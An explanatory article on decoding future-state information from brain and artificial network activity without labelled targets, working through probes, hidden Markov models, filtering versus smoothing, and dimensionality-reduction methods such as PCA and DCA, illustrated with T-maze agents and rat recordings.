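# Unsupervised decoding of future states from network activity

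## What decoding the future without labelled targets means

In neuroscience and machine learning, decoding means working out what a network's *activity* carries information about. In a brain recording, activity is often measured as spike counts, the number of times each neuron fired in a short window. In an artificial neural network, it consists of activations, the values that the network's units take while it runs.

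Most decoding concerns the present, such as where a rat is standing or what kind of word a language model has just read. But the present activity of a network that moves through an environment or writes out a sequence may also carry *future-state content*, which is information about a later state, action or observation. Researchers usually look for this content by training a decoder on recordings labelled with what happened next. Without labelled targets, they can instead fit a model to the activity alone and then check whether any part of the model corresponds to what the network went on to do.

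A T-maze, a corridor that ends in a fork with a reward down one arm, illustrates the difference. Neuroscientists run rats and mice through real T-mazes, and AI researchers train agents in simulated ones. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) uses a version in which only the agent's first observation indicates which arm holds the reward. The agent has to remember this along a corridor of 50 or 100 steps.

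*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small version of the task in which the agent receives three binary digits at each step. At the start, the digits are 1, 1, 0 if the goal is on one side and 0, 1, 1 if it is on the other. They are always 1, 0, 1 along the corridor and 0, 1, 0 at the fork. Some of the networks have a memory of only six numbers, which they update at every step.

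Suppose an agent has learned this task, and a researcher reads its six numbers ten steps before the fork. The incoming digits are the same whichever way the agent will turn. If the six numbers still differ between runs that end in a left turn and runs that end in a right turn, the activity carries future-state content about the turn. The *lag*, the number of time steps between the activity and the observation it is matched to, is ten here.

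In the 50-step maze of Lambrechts and colleagues, the agent can be in 102 situations before the run ends, because there are 51 squares and two possible sides for the treasure. Identifying one of 102 equally likely situations takes 6.67 bits of information, 5.67 for the square and one for the side. The researchers estimated that the best agents' activity carried about 6.5 bits, nearly all of this information, but only the bit for the side determines the coming turn.

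### Two routes from activity to the turn

A *supervised probe* is a small model that learns from labelled examples to predict a chosen target from activity. For the T-maze, the researcher might record 1,000 runs and pair the six numbers from ten steps before the fork with the turn that followed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the activity, W is a set of weights, b is a constant, and g converts the weighted sum into a prediction ŷ, in this case the probability of a left turn. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the prediction error on the labelled pairs. The researcher then tests the probe on runs not used in training.

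*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Alain and Bengio, introduced probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. Probe scores are easy to over-interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that researchers often take a good score to mean that the information is present and easy to extract, and a poor score to mean that it is missing. But a poor score may also mean that the probe was too simple, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and a good score doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe found.

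The unsupervised route starts from the same 1,000 runs, but the researcher gives only the activity, without the turns, to a procedure that looks for structure in it. A hidden Markov model treats the activity as the output of an unseen state that switches among a fixed number of values. Clustering groups moments with similar activity, and a low-dimensional projection finds a few axes that summarise how the activity varies. A sparse dictionary rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Each resulting hidden state, cluster, axis or dictionary entry is called a *component*. Only after finding the components does the researcher compare them with the turns, checking, for example, whether state 7 ten steps before the fork tends to precede a left turn. This check is called *post-hoc matching*.

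Maboudi, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering temporal structure in hippocampal output patterns*, took this approach with rats on a straight track. They fitted a hidden Markov model with 30 states to short bursts of activity in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. They used only bursts from when the rat was not running, and did not use its position to fit the model. They then applied the fitted model to activity from running periods, mapped each state to the positions where it was likely, and used that map to estimate the rat's position. In their example session the median error was 5 cm, compared with 47 cm when they scrambled the positions before building the map. This decodes the rat's present position, but a search for future-state content would follow the same order of steps.

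Labels give a probe an advantage over unsupervised clustering. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), which compares the two approaches on image classifiers, describes this advantage in terms of density. A probe can divide an evenly dense cloud of points because the labels determine where the boundary goes. A clustering method that looks for dense regions can divide the cloud only where it thins out. The T-maze adds a further difficulty, since most of the information in the agent's activity concerns its position. A clustering into two groups could separate the early corridor from the late corridor and miss the turn altogether. An unsupervised fit that finds nothing about the future is therefore fairly weak evidence that the activity contains no such information.

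### How much supervision is left

Methods described as "unsupervised" vary, and they often still use labels at some stage. The table orders them by how much the labels can affect the result.

| Use of labels | What the researcher does in the T-maze |
|---|---|
| None at any stage | Fits a model to the activity and describes its structure, such as which state follows which, without looking at the turns |
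| To name components | Finishes the fit, then uses the turns to establish that state 7 goes with "left" |
| To choose components | Fits 30 states, then keeps the two that best predict the turn |
| Hidden in the data or the training objective | Leaves the turns out of the fit, but lets behaviour decide which activity goes into it or what it rewards |
| Throughout | Trains a probe on pairs of activity and turn |

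Maboudi and colleagues tested, without using any labels, whether each burst fitted their model better than it fitted copies of the model with scrambled transitions between states. A better fit shows that the burst contains an orderly sequence. The test requires no map of the track, but it can't identify what the sequence represents.

Naming the decoded states takes very little supervision in the best case. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, reduced the activity of mouse hippocampal neurons to a few dimensions and found that the periods of running formed a line that matched the track. They couldn't tell from the activity which end of the line was which end of the track, so they used the mouse's recorded position to make that one binary choice. A T-maze agent with two clean clusters would also require one binary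 choice, which cluster to label left and which to label right.

Choosing components is a bigger step than naming them, although the two can look alike in a paper. A researcher who names all 30 states reports every one, whatever it turns out to be. But searching the 30 for the best predictor of the turn uses the turns to build the decoder, and the chosen state's score will overstate how well it predicts them.

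Labels can enter a fit unnoticed through the way the data are selected or paired, or through the training objective. Maboudi and colleagues used running speed, a behavioural measurement, to select the periods for their fit. They also reported similar results when they selected the periods by a brain rhythm instead, which is a good way to address this concern. Pairing runs by outcome is a more serious problem. Suppose the researcher fits axes to the difference in activity between a run that reached the treasure and a run from the same start that did not. No label enters the fit, yet the leading axis will very probably separate success from failure, because the pairing put that difference into the data. An extra training objective can have a similar effect. If a sparse dictionary has to preserve the agent's chosen action as well as reproduce its activity, its entries will tend to represent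 whatever drives actions, so it is unsurprising if they predict actions.

Garon, Keeley and Williams (2026), in *Tracking the Fidelity of Internal Neural Representations with Error-In-Variables Regression*, represent the degree of supervision with a parameter, κ. Their model infers a hidden variable, such as the position that a rat's neurons represent, and κ sets how closely it must follow the measured position. When κ is very large, the method is an ordinary supervised fit. As κ approaches zero, the measurements stop influencing the fit. The researchers choose κ by testing which value best predicts held-out data. When they decoded the position of rats moving in the dark, intermediate values did best in all five recordings.

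They criticize fitting first and matching later because they think the two-step approach wastes information and leaves the answer under-constrained. One of their tests supports this view. In an example session with the lights on, the unsupervised version inferred positions on average 31.6 cm from the measured ones, compared with 20.7 cm for the version with a tuned κ. The unsupervised version also merged separate firing fields of the same neuron. A gap between inferred and measured position need not be an error, since a brain can represent a place where the animal is not, but merged fields are harder to explain this way. The "unsupervised" fit started from tuning curves (descriptions of how each neuron's firing depends on position) that the researchers had fitted with the position labels, but it still drifted away from them.

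### Why anyone would do without labels

A probe therefore looks like the better tool whenever the researcher has the labels and knows what to look for, but often one of those conditions isn't met.

The later outcome may be missing from the record. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) wanted to predict events such as the destruction of a tower from the network activity of a system that OpenAI trained to play the team game Dota 2. Training ran on slices of 34 seconds, and many of the events fell outside the slice. They kept the method supervised. The label for an event was 1 just before it happened and shrank by a constant factor for every frame further back, and at the edge of a slice they used the decoder's own current prediction in place of the unseen future. The problem is harder to solve for sleep. Rubin and colleagues applied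 their method to the activity of head-direction neurons during REM sleep, when the head isn't turning and no behaviour corresponds to that activity. They still found the activity arranged in a ring, as it was when the mice were awake.

A plan may also be abandoned. In one of the matches that Raiman and colleagues examined, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base until an enemy hero arrived to defend it, and then the prediction disappeared. Similarly, *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* describes rapid sequences of activity in rats hesitating at a fork, which run towards each arm in turn. A probe trained on the arm the rat finally took would treat half of this activity as noise. An unsupervised component can pick up the abandoned option just as well as the chosen one. Fitting it requires no labels, but to name it, the researcher still needs other occasions on which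 the animal took that option.

In other cases, nobody knows which variable to decode, and a probe can only test for a target that somebody thought of. When Rubin and colleagues clustered activity from the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal brain region, they found the same states at both ends of the track. The activity reflected how far the mouse had come since the start of its current run, in whichever direction it was running. The researchers named this variable "trajectory phase", and it explained 67% of the variance in activity, against 48% for elapsed time and 40% for speed and acceleration together. A probe for position, the natural choice, would have missed this variable. Bagi, Brecht and Sanguinetti-Scheck (2022), in *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek*, give a related reason. No two trials of free play are identical, so labels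 fixed in advance fit the behaviour badly. Not knowing what to label seems to be the strongest case for unsupervised decoding, since better record-keeping would not solve that problem.

### Is the match real, and is it about the future?

Every claim to have decoded the future in this way has to survive two doubts.

One is chance. Suppose the researcher has 20 runs of the T-maze agent and 30 components, each of which is on or off before the fork and is unrelated to the turn. Each component has about a 4% chance of agreeing with the turn, or with its opposite, in at least 15 of the 20 runs. If the components are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is about 72%. Trying several lags raises that chance further. Picking the best of many candidates inflates the match score, which is called *selection bias*.

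The other doubt is whether a genuine match shows that the decoder found the future state or only a memory that predicts it. The T-maze agent turns left because it remembers a cue on the left, so as long as it makes no mistakes, its memory of the cue and its coming turn carry the same information. The same problem arises with animals. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, rats had to alternate between two side arms, and after training they chose correctly on about 81% of the relevant trials. A decoder that picked up only the memory of the last arm would therefore predict the next arm about four times in five.

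Posture and movement can mislead in the same way. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reviews neurons that fire differently on a shared stretch of maze depending on where the animal came from or where it will go. In one of the original T-maze experiments, 94% of the location-sensitive neurons active on the stem distinguished left runs from right runs. After the experimenters allowed for speed, head direction and sideways position, 67% still did. Duvelle and colleagues note that the remaining signal could represent the goal, the path, the current state of the task, or a rule such as "turn left at the fork".

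Activity that seems to predict an animal's future choice sometimes reveals little beyond its current position and heading. Krumin, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex*, recorded 7,646 neurons in mice that walked down a virtual corridor and turned into one of two arms. The neurons seemed to fire in different sequences before left and right choices. But the mice began to veer towards their chosen side well before the end of the corridor, and a model given only their current position and heading reproduced the sequences. Adding the final choice to the model improved its correlation with the activity by 0.4%.

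The natural safeguard is a *present-state baseline*, which measures how well the current state or input alone predicts the future. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this baseline to test whether the activity of agents playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban improved predictions of their next five actions. The activity helped moderately for agents without an explicit planning procedure. Chung and colleagues suggest that it may store a plan, or may only describe the present board in a form that a predictor learns from more easily, but they don't decide between these explanations. Beating the baseline is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the activity represents the future.

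## Fitting a hidden Markov model to population activity

Like clustering, a hidden Markov model (HMM) groups similar moments, but it also estimates how likely each group is to follow each of the others. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out that this use of timing reduces spurious jumps between groups. A fitted HMM can also forecast which group comes next, which makes it well suited to questions about the future.

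### The model

The researcher first divides the recording into time bins. The model assumes that in each bin t the network is in one of K hidden states, sₜ, and that this state sets the probabilities of the observed activity, yₜ. Three sets of numbers define it:

- the initial distribution, πᵢ = Pr(s₁ = i)
- the transition matrix, Pᵢⱼ = Pr(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i), whose diagonal entries Pᵢᵢ are the probabilities of staying in the same state
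- the emission probabilities, eᵢ(yₜ) = Pr(yₜ | sₜ = i)

For spike counts, the usual emission model is a Poisson distribution for each neuron. If neuron n fires λᵢₙ spikes per bin on average in state i, then

eᵢ(yₜ) = ∏ₙ exp(−λᵢₙ) · λᵢₙ^(yₜₙ) / yₜₙ!

The product treats the neurons as independent within a state. Maboudi and colleagues chose this model for their hippocampal recordings because it needs only one number per neuron per state.

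Activations in an artificial network can be negative or fractional, so researchers replace the Poisson distribution with a Gaussian, which has a mean vector μᵢ and a covariance matrix Σᵢ for each state. For activity with 2,048 dimensions, each state would need about 2.1 million parameters, mostly for the covariance matrix, compared with 65 for activity with ten dimensions. Researchers therefore tend to project the activity onto a few dimensions first. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) does this for the activations of a language model, on the grounds that modelling all 2,048 dimensions directly is often infeasible. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), which tracks how a network's weights change as its training data drift, also projects first and then uses a diagonal covariance, which ignores correlations between dimensions. Projection may, however, discard a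 small signal about a coming turn.

Hidden states describe the activity, but the network may contain no discrete switch that corresponds to them. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce the output statistics of HMMs. The networks did this with continuous activity, which settled towards a single point without input. A small set of "kick neurons" started the transitions between regions of activity.

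### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

Estimating the parameters of an HMM would only require counting and averaging if the researcher knew the hidden states. Because the states are unknown, expectation-maximisation, called the Baum–Welch algorithm when applied to an HMM, starts from a guess at the parameters. It uses the guess to calculate how likely each state is at each moment, re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats the two steps.

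The expectation step estimates the states with the forward-backward algorithm. The forward pass starts with α₁(i) = πᵢ eᵢ(y₁) and moves through the recording:

αₜ(j) = eⱼ(yₜ) · Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) Pᵢⱼ

Here αₜ(j) is the joint probability of the activity up to bin t and of being in state j in that bin. The recursion avoids listing every possible path. With 30 states and ten bins there are about 590 trillion paths, but each forward step combines only 900 pairs of states.

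The backward pass begins at the end of the recording, where β is 1 for every state, and moves towards the start:

βₜ(i) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ eⱼ(yₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j)

The quantity βₜ(i) is the probability of all later activity if the network is in state i at bin t. Multiplying αₜ(i) by βₜ(i) and rescaling the results to sum to 1 across states gives γₜ(i), the probability of state i given the whole recording. Rescaling the product αₜ(i) Pᵢⱼ eⱼ(yₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j) to sum to 1 across all pairs of states gives ξₜ(i,j), the probability that the network moved from i to j between bins t and t+1, again given the whole recording.

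One neuron recorded over two bins makes an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose the neuron averages one spike per bin in a low-rate state and four in a high-rate state. Both states are equally likely at the start, and each has a 0.9 probability of continuing into the next bin. The neuron fires three spikes in the first bin and none in the second.

| Quantity for the first bin | Low-rate state | High-rate state |
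|---|---|---|
| Probability of three spikes | 0.061 | 0.195 |
| Probability of the state, given the first bin | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Probability of no spikes in the second bin (β) | 0.333 | 0.053 |
| Probability of the state, given both bins (γ) | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The maximisation step then updates the parameters, using these probabilities as fractional counts:

Pᵢⱼ = Σₜ ξₜ(i,j) / Σₜ γₜ(i)

λᵢₙ = Σₜ γₜ(i) yₜₙ / Σₜ γₜ(i)

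The sums for P stop one bin before the end, because the last bin has no successor. In the example, 34% of the first bin counts towards the high-rate state's firing rate and 66% towards the low-rate state's. The new initial distribution is the average of γ₁ over all runs. For Gaussian emissions, the means and covariances are weighted averages of the same kind.

The two steps repeat until the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model, stops rising. Maboudi and colleagues set a minimum firing rate of 0.001 spikes per bin. Without this minimum, a neuron that happened to be silent throughout a state's training bins would get a rate of zero for that state, and a single later spike from that neuron would rule the state out.

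### Choosing the settings

Bin width affects what the model can detect. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* uses 1 ms bins, each of which usually contains at most one spike across all recorded neurons. This locates switches precisely but suits only small recordings. Li and La Camera (2025), in *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation*, calculate that among 100 neurons firing five times a second, more than one will fire in 26% of 2 ms bins. Poisson counts allow wider bins, such as the 20 ms of Maboudi and colleagues or the 40 ms of *Latent dynamics of primary sensory cortical population activity structured by fluctuations*. Wider bins contain more spikes but locate switches less precisely. They also create a problem for prediction, because a bin that begins before a turn and ends after it contains activity from the turn itself.

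Artificial networks require a similar choice. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses one activation vector from the end of each sentence in a language model's written reasoning, so a lag of one in its data is a whole sentence.

The number of states is harder to choose. The standard approach is cross-validation, in which models with different numbers of states are fitted to part of the data and their likelihoods are compared on the rest. Li and La Camera found that the held-out likelihood usually kept rising or levelled off as states were added, instead of peaking and then falling as expected from overfitting. This happens because surplus states can act as noisy copies of existing ones. When they fitted a 12-state model to data simulated with ten states, the two extra states duplicated two of the true ones.

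Some researchers look for the "elbow" where the curve flattens. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* automates this search over models with 2 to 21 states. Others use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each parameter:

BIC = −2 · log-likelihood + (number of parameters) · ln(number of bins)

With 15,000 bins, BIC's penalty is about 9.6 per parameter, compared with 2 under the similar Akaike criterion (AIC). In Li and La Camera's simulations, BIC usually recovered the true number of states with 20 neurons. With ten neurons, it chose too few states when there were actually 20 or more, while AIC tended to choose too many. These results are encouraging, but the simulated data came from the same kind of switching Poisson process that the model assumes. Li and La Camera also acknowledge that the derivation of BIC doesn't hold for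 HMMs.

BIC may also choose too few states to capture future-state content. If the memory of a left or right cue changes the activity only slightly, separate "left corridor" and "right corridor" states may not improve the likelihood enough to offset the penalty for their extra parameters. It seems safer to report results over a range of state numbers. Maboudi and colleagues found similar results from 20 to 100 states. Picking the number that best predicts the turn would use the turn labels to choose the model, so the method would no longer be fully unsupervised.

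Expectation-maximisation can also stop at a local optimum, so researchers run it from many random starting points. Li and La Camera compared smaller sets of starts with 1,000 starts on their rat recordings. With 100 or more starts, the chosen number of states differed from the 1,000-start result in at most 20% of cases, and only by one. Starting from clusters of the activity gave no clear improvement. The numbering of the states is arbitrary, so state 7 in one fit may be state 12 in another. A claim about a particular state should still hold when the model is refitted, and checking this requires matching states across fits by similarity.

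Another common problem is a decoded sequence that flickers between states faster than the activity could plausibly change. In one recording from the taste cortex of rats, BIC selected eight states and the decoding flickered, although states there normally last 300 to 1,000 ms. Li and La Camera's remedy was a "sticky" HMM, which requires every stay probability to exceed a threshold θ:

θ = 1 − (bin width) / (mean state duration)

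With θ = 0.8, states last at least five bins on average. The sticky model converged only with three states or fewer, and BIC selected three. Li and La Camera judged by eye that the three-state model was the only sensible description of the recording.

The minimum self-transition probability has to suit the activity being modeled. In 50 ms bins, a minimum of 0.8 implies that states last at least 250 ms on average, but some of the hippocampal bursts that Maboudi and colleagues studied lasted only 80 ms. A sticky model tuned for taste cortex would miss the sequence of states within such a burst.

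A prior can instead favour staying in the same state without requiring it, but Li and La Camera found this less effective against flickering. The update that Harrasse and colleagues give for their prior adds the same constant to every transition, which makes the transition probabilities more equal, although they describe the prior as encouraging persistence. Removing the prior made little difference to their results.

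### Why a smoothed state cannot show anticipation

In the worked example, filtering uses only the activity up to and including the bin in question, and gives a probability of 0.76 for the high-rate state in the first bin. Smoothing uses the whole recording, here both bins, and gives 0.34. Both calculations include the three spikes in the first bin, so the difference comes entirely from the silence in the second.

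Suppose that the animal begins a left turn in the second bin and that turning silences the neuron. Over many runs, the researcher notices that the low-rate state coincides with left turns. The smoothed estimate gives a probability of 0.66 that the network was already in that state one bin before the turn. The activity in that earlier bin favored the high-rate state, and the silence caused by the turn changed the estimate, so the activity only appears to anticipate the turn.

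This mistake is easy to make because standard decoding methods use later activity. Li and La Camera describe two routine methods. Posterior decoding picks the most probable state in each bin, normally from the smoothed probabilities. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states for the whole recording. In the example, Viterbi decoding labels both bins low-rate, despite the three spikes.

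Sticky transitions make the problem worse because an event can influence smoothed states much further back, unless the activity in between clearly indicates a different state. In a symmetric two-state model, the correlation between states ten bins apart is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, when the stay probability is 0.9, and about 0.82 when it is 0.99.

*A state-space framework for causal detection of hippocampal ripple-replay events* (Zeng and Eden, 2025) shows that using later data can distort the estimated timing of events. The study simulated replay, in which the hippocampus of a resting animal repeats firing patterns from earlier behaviour, so the start of each event was known. A conventional detector that used past and future data sometimes reported an event before it had started. The study's state-space model, run as a filter that used only data up to the current moment, detected 194 of 198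 events with no false alarms. Run as a smoother, which also used later data, the model estimated the replayed position more accurately. Smoothing is therefore better for reconstructing what happened, but a test of anticipation needs filtering.

The conventional detector's preprocessing used later data, because its frequency filter drew on samples from before and after each time point and its rescaling was based on the whole session. Similar preprocessing before an HMM would bring later data into even a filtered estimate, which is meant to use only data up to the current time.

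Later activity also affects one of Harrasse and colleagues' tests. Each of their hidden states has its own rule for predicting the next activity vector from the current one. Shuffling which state applied at which step made the predictions much worse, so they concluded that the states capture distinct dynamics. They had assigned the states using the whole reasoning trace, though, including the vectors being predicted. The result supports the view that the states differ, but it doesn't show how well a state identified in real time would predict the next step.

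Cutting off the recording before the event solves the problem, because there is then no later data for smoothing to use. In another experiment, Harrasse and colleagues had a model write the first quarter of several answers, scored these openings partly by their hidden states, and continued only the best one. The rest of the answer had not yet been written, so it could not influence the states. This method was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons than a standard one, which samples several full answers and takes the most common. The average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. However, the score combined several measures, so the gain can't be credited to the hidden states alone.

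### Forecasting the next hidden state

Once the researcher has a filtered estimate, the transition matrix turns it into a forecast:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ = j | y₁, …, yₜ) = Σᵢ Pr(sₜ = i | y₁, …, yₜ) · Pᵢⱼ

In the example, the probability of the high-rate state in the second bin is 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1, or about 0.71. The model therefore forecasts about 3.1 spikes on average and assigns a probability of only 12% to the silence that followed. Applying the matrix repeatedly gives forecasts further ahead. Ten bins ahead, the probability of the high-rate state is 0.53, so the forecast of the state is barely better than chance.

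The likelihood of a recording is the product of one-step forecasts, each evaluated at the activity that came next. Held-out likelihood therefore measures how well a model predicts activity one bin ahead, and a model that scores well may still predict poorly ten bins ahead.

The model forecasts only activity, since it has no information about corridors, arms or turns. If it forecasts that state 12 will follow state 7, it is predicting that one firing pattern will probably give way to another. To connect that forecast with a left turn, the researcher has to match the states to the agent's behavior afterwards. Even then, a correct forecast does not necessarily mean that the network anticipated anything. If each state corresponds to a square of the corridor, square 11 will follow square 10 in the transition matrix because the agent walked that way in many of the runs used to estimate it.

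### Long plans and switching linear models

Under the first-order Markov assumption, the next hidden state depends only on the current one. The activity can still depend on the distant past, but only through the current hidden state. Box, Jones and Whiteley (2016), in *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay*, note that the observations in such a model are not Markovian once the hidden states are left out.

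This means that long plans require many states. If the T-maze model has a single "corridor" state, the cue is lost as soon as the agent enters the corridor, so preserving it requires separate corridor states for left and right. A plan with five independent yes-or-no choices still to come would require 32 versions of every state. A 30-state model can carry at most 4.9 bits from one bin to the next, compared with the roughly 6.5 bits that Lambrechts and colleagues estimated in the activity of their best agents.

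The assumption also prevents a single state from representing a fixed duration. If a corridor always takes exactly 50 steps, a one-state model needs a stay probability of 0.98 to match the average duration. It then predicts that 18% of runs will leave the corridor within the first ten steps. Li and La Camera mention an alternative, hidden semi-Markov models, which allow other distributions of state durations.

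Harrasse and colleagues tested the first-order Markov assumption on their decoded states. In a first-order chain, the probabilities of moving between states in two steps should equal the one-step transition matrix multiplied by itself. State sequences from their reasoning models came closer to this than shuffled sequences did, and a first-order chain usually had a better BIC than a second-order one. The evidence is fairly weak, because they had decoded the states with a first-order model in the first place. BIC also penalises a second-order chain heavily, since with five states it has 100 free transition probabilities instead of 20.

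A *switching linear dynamical system* relaxes the restriction by adding a continuous state, xₜ, to the discrete one. *Composing graphical models with neural networks for structured representations and fast inference* (2016) uses such a system to divide video of behaviour into segments. The discrete state still follows a Markov chain, but it now selects a linear rule for how the continuous state changes:

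xₜ₊₁ = Aₖxₜ + bₖ + noise, where k is the current discrete state

The continuous state can hold a memory of the cue or track progress along the corridor, so the model doesn't need a separate discrete state for every combination. Harrasse and colleagues used a version in which x is the projected activity itself. The forward-backward algorithm still works, with Aₖxₜ + bₖ as the mean of the Gaussian. If x is also hidden, researchers generally have to use approximate inference.

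In the standard version, the discrete state's switching probabilities do not depend on the continuous state x, so the model can track the agent's progress along the corridor but cannot use it to predict when the corridor will end. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) removed this limitation by letting the switching probabilities depend on x. The model can then learn that a switch becomes likely as x approaches a particular value, such as its value at the fork.

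## Clustering trajectories and reducing their dimensions

Researchers often start with methods simpler than a switching model. These methods treat the activity in each time bin as a point and look for axes or groups among the points, mostly ignoring their order. The results depend on the quantity being optimised, which is usually variance, so these methods can easily miss a plan that changes the activity only slightly.

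### Axes, clusters and maps

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If C is the covariance matrix of the activity, the first axis is the unit vector w that maximises

wᵀCw

This is the variance along w, and the solutions are the eigenvectors of C. Researchers usually keep enough axes to account for a chosen share of the variance, such as 95%. Once the axes are fixed, the projection of each bin depends on that bin alone, so PCA doesn't mix later activity into earlier bins as smoothing does.

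*K-means* divides the points into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. No round increases the total squared distance between the points and their centres. Like expectation-maximisation, k-means can stop at a local optimum, so it needs to be run from several sets of starting centres.

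t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods that map the full activity into two or three dimensions while keeping close neighbours close together. They can preserve a curved shape, such as a ring, that a projection onto a few straight axes would distort. But distances between well-separated groups on the map mean little, and the map changes with settings such as the number of neighbours.

### How a small plan goes missing

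Suppose the activity has two axes. One follows the agent's position and has a standard deviation of 5. The other encodes its plan as +1 for left and −1 for right, each half the time. The variances are 25 and 1, so PCA makes position the first axis, and the plan accounts for 1/26 of the variance, or about 4%. A researcher who keeps only enough axes to explain 95% of the variance would keep position and discard the plan.

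K-means with two clusters also splits the data by position rather than by plan. If positions are normally distributed, splitting them at the middle gives two clusters centred about 4 units either side of it, which removes 2/π of the variance, or 15.9. Splitting by plan removes only 1. If positions are spread evenly along a corridor, splitting by position removes even more, 18.75.

Using more clusters eventually helps separate the plans. With evenly spread positions, cutting the corridor into ten stretches leaves 1.25 units of variance, while cutting it into five stretches and dividing each by plan leaves 1. But the extra clusters may split the data along noisy axes first, and each one is another candidate for a chance match. Rescaling each axis to unit variance also helps, because splitting by plan then removes more variance than splitting by position. In a real recording, however, rescaling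 magnifies axes that contain only noise.

Methods that build maps from nearest neighbours, such as UMAP, depend less on variance. If 1,000 moments are spread evenly over the example, the 100 nearest neighbours of a typical moment lie within about 1.7 units of it. Every moment with the opposite plan is at least 2 units away, so UMAP could keep the two plans apart. Noise quickly undermines this separation. Fifty more axes, each carrying noise with a standard deviation of 1, would add an average of 100 to the squared distance between two moments, varying by about 20 from pair to pair. That variation is much larger than the 4 that opposite plans add.

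### Clustering whole runs

A researcher can instead cluster whole stretches of activity. In the T-maze, they could average the activity over the corridor in each run, or join the six numbers from each of 50 steps into one list of 300. Every run passes through the same squares, so position contributes equally to all of them and no longer separates the points. Averaging also reduces noise. If the noise is independent at each step with a standard deviation of 3, averaging over 50 steps lowers that to about 0.42, while the signal from a constant plan stays the same size.

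Joined lists have to line up in time, though. In a 50-step corridor where position has a standard deviation of 5, each step shifts the activity by about 0.35 units. A run six steps late differs from the others by about 2.1 units at every step, slightly more than the gap between the two plans.

Clustering stretches also loses detail about timing, because one label for the whole corridor can't show when the plan formed. The signal from a plan that the agent abandoned halfway would also partly cancel out. The stretch must end before the turn, and the lag starts at its last step because the label depends on everything up to that point.

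### Looking for predictable activity

Clark, Livezey and Bouchard (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis*, replaced variance with *predictive information*, the amount by which past activity reduces uncertainty about future activity:

I = H(future) − H(future | past)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Dynamical components analysis (DCA) searches for the axes on which a window of past bins is most informative about an equally long window of future bins. It treats the activity as Gaussian, so it needs only the covariances between bins. Noise that is independent from bin to bin has no predictive information, however large its variance.

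Clark and colleagues tested DCA by embedding a three-dimensional chaotic system in 30 dimensions and adding noise that was stronger in some directions than in others. When the noise had much more variance than the system, PCA mainly recovered the noise, while DCA still recovered the system. They also fitted both methods to recordings of 109 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and 55 in a rat's hippocampus. Decoders predicted the present and future positions of the monkey's cursor and of the rat better from the DCA axes than from the PCA axes. Behavioural data were used to train the decoders but not to fit DCA or PCA. On daily temperatures from 30 cities, the two methods performed about equally, which Clark and colleagues attribute to a closer alignment between variance and dynamics.

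For a single Gaussian signal whose next value depends only on its current one, the predictive information is

I = −½ ln(1 − φ²)

Here φ is the correlation between neighbouring bins, and I is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Multiplying the signal by a constant doesn't change φ, so a small signal no longer puts a plan at a disadvantage.

*Slow feature analysis* is an older method with a similar aim. It rescales signals to unit variance and finds those that change least from bin to bin. The mean squared change is 2(1 − φ), so when correlations are positive and only one axis is needed, it finds the same axis as DCA with one-bin windows. A signal that flips at nearly every step is highly predictable but fast, so DCA ranks it high and slow feature analysis ranks it low. DCA can also use longer windows, and it generally gave better predictions than slow feature analysis in all four of Clark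 and colleagues' datasets.

In the table, the agent's position has φ = 0.90 because the agent wanders back and forth, and its plan has φ = 0.99 because the agent rarely changes it.

| Method | Quantity | Position | Plan | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance | 25 | 1 | Position |
| K-means, two clusters | Variance removed by the split | 15.9 | 1 | Position |
| Slow feature analysis | Mean squared change at unit variance | 0.20 | 0.02 | Plan |
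| DCA, one-bin windows | Predictive information (nats) | 0.83 | 1.96 | Plan |

The figure of 1.96 overstates how much information the plan carries from one bin to the next. A variable with two values can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the exact value for this plan is 0.66, which is less than the 0.83 for position. DCA ranks the plan first only because it wrongly assumes that the activity is Gaussian, which happens to help here.

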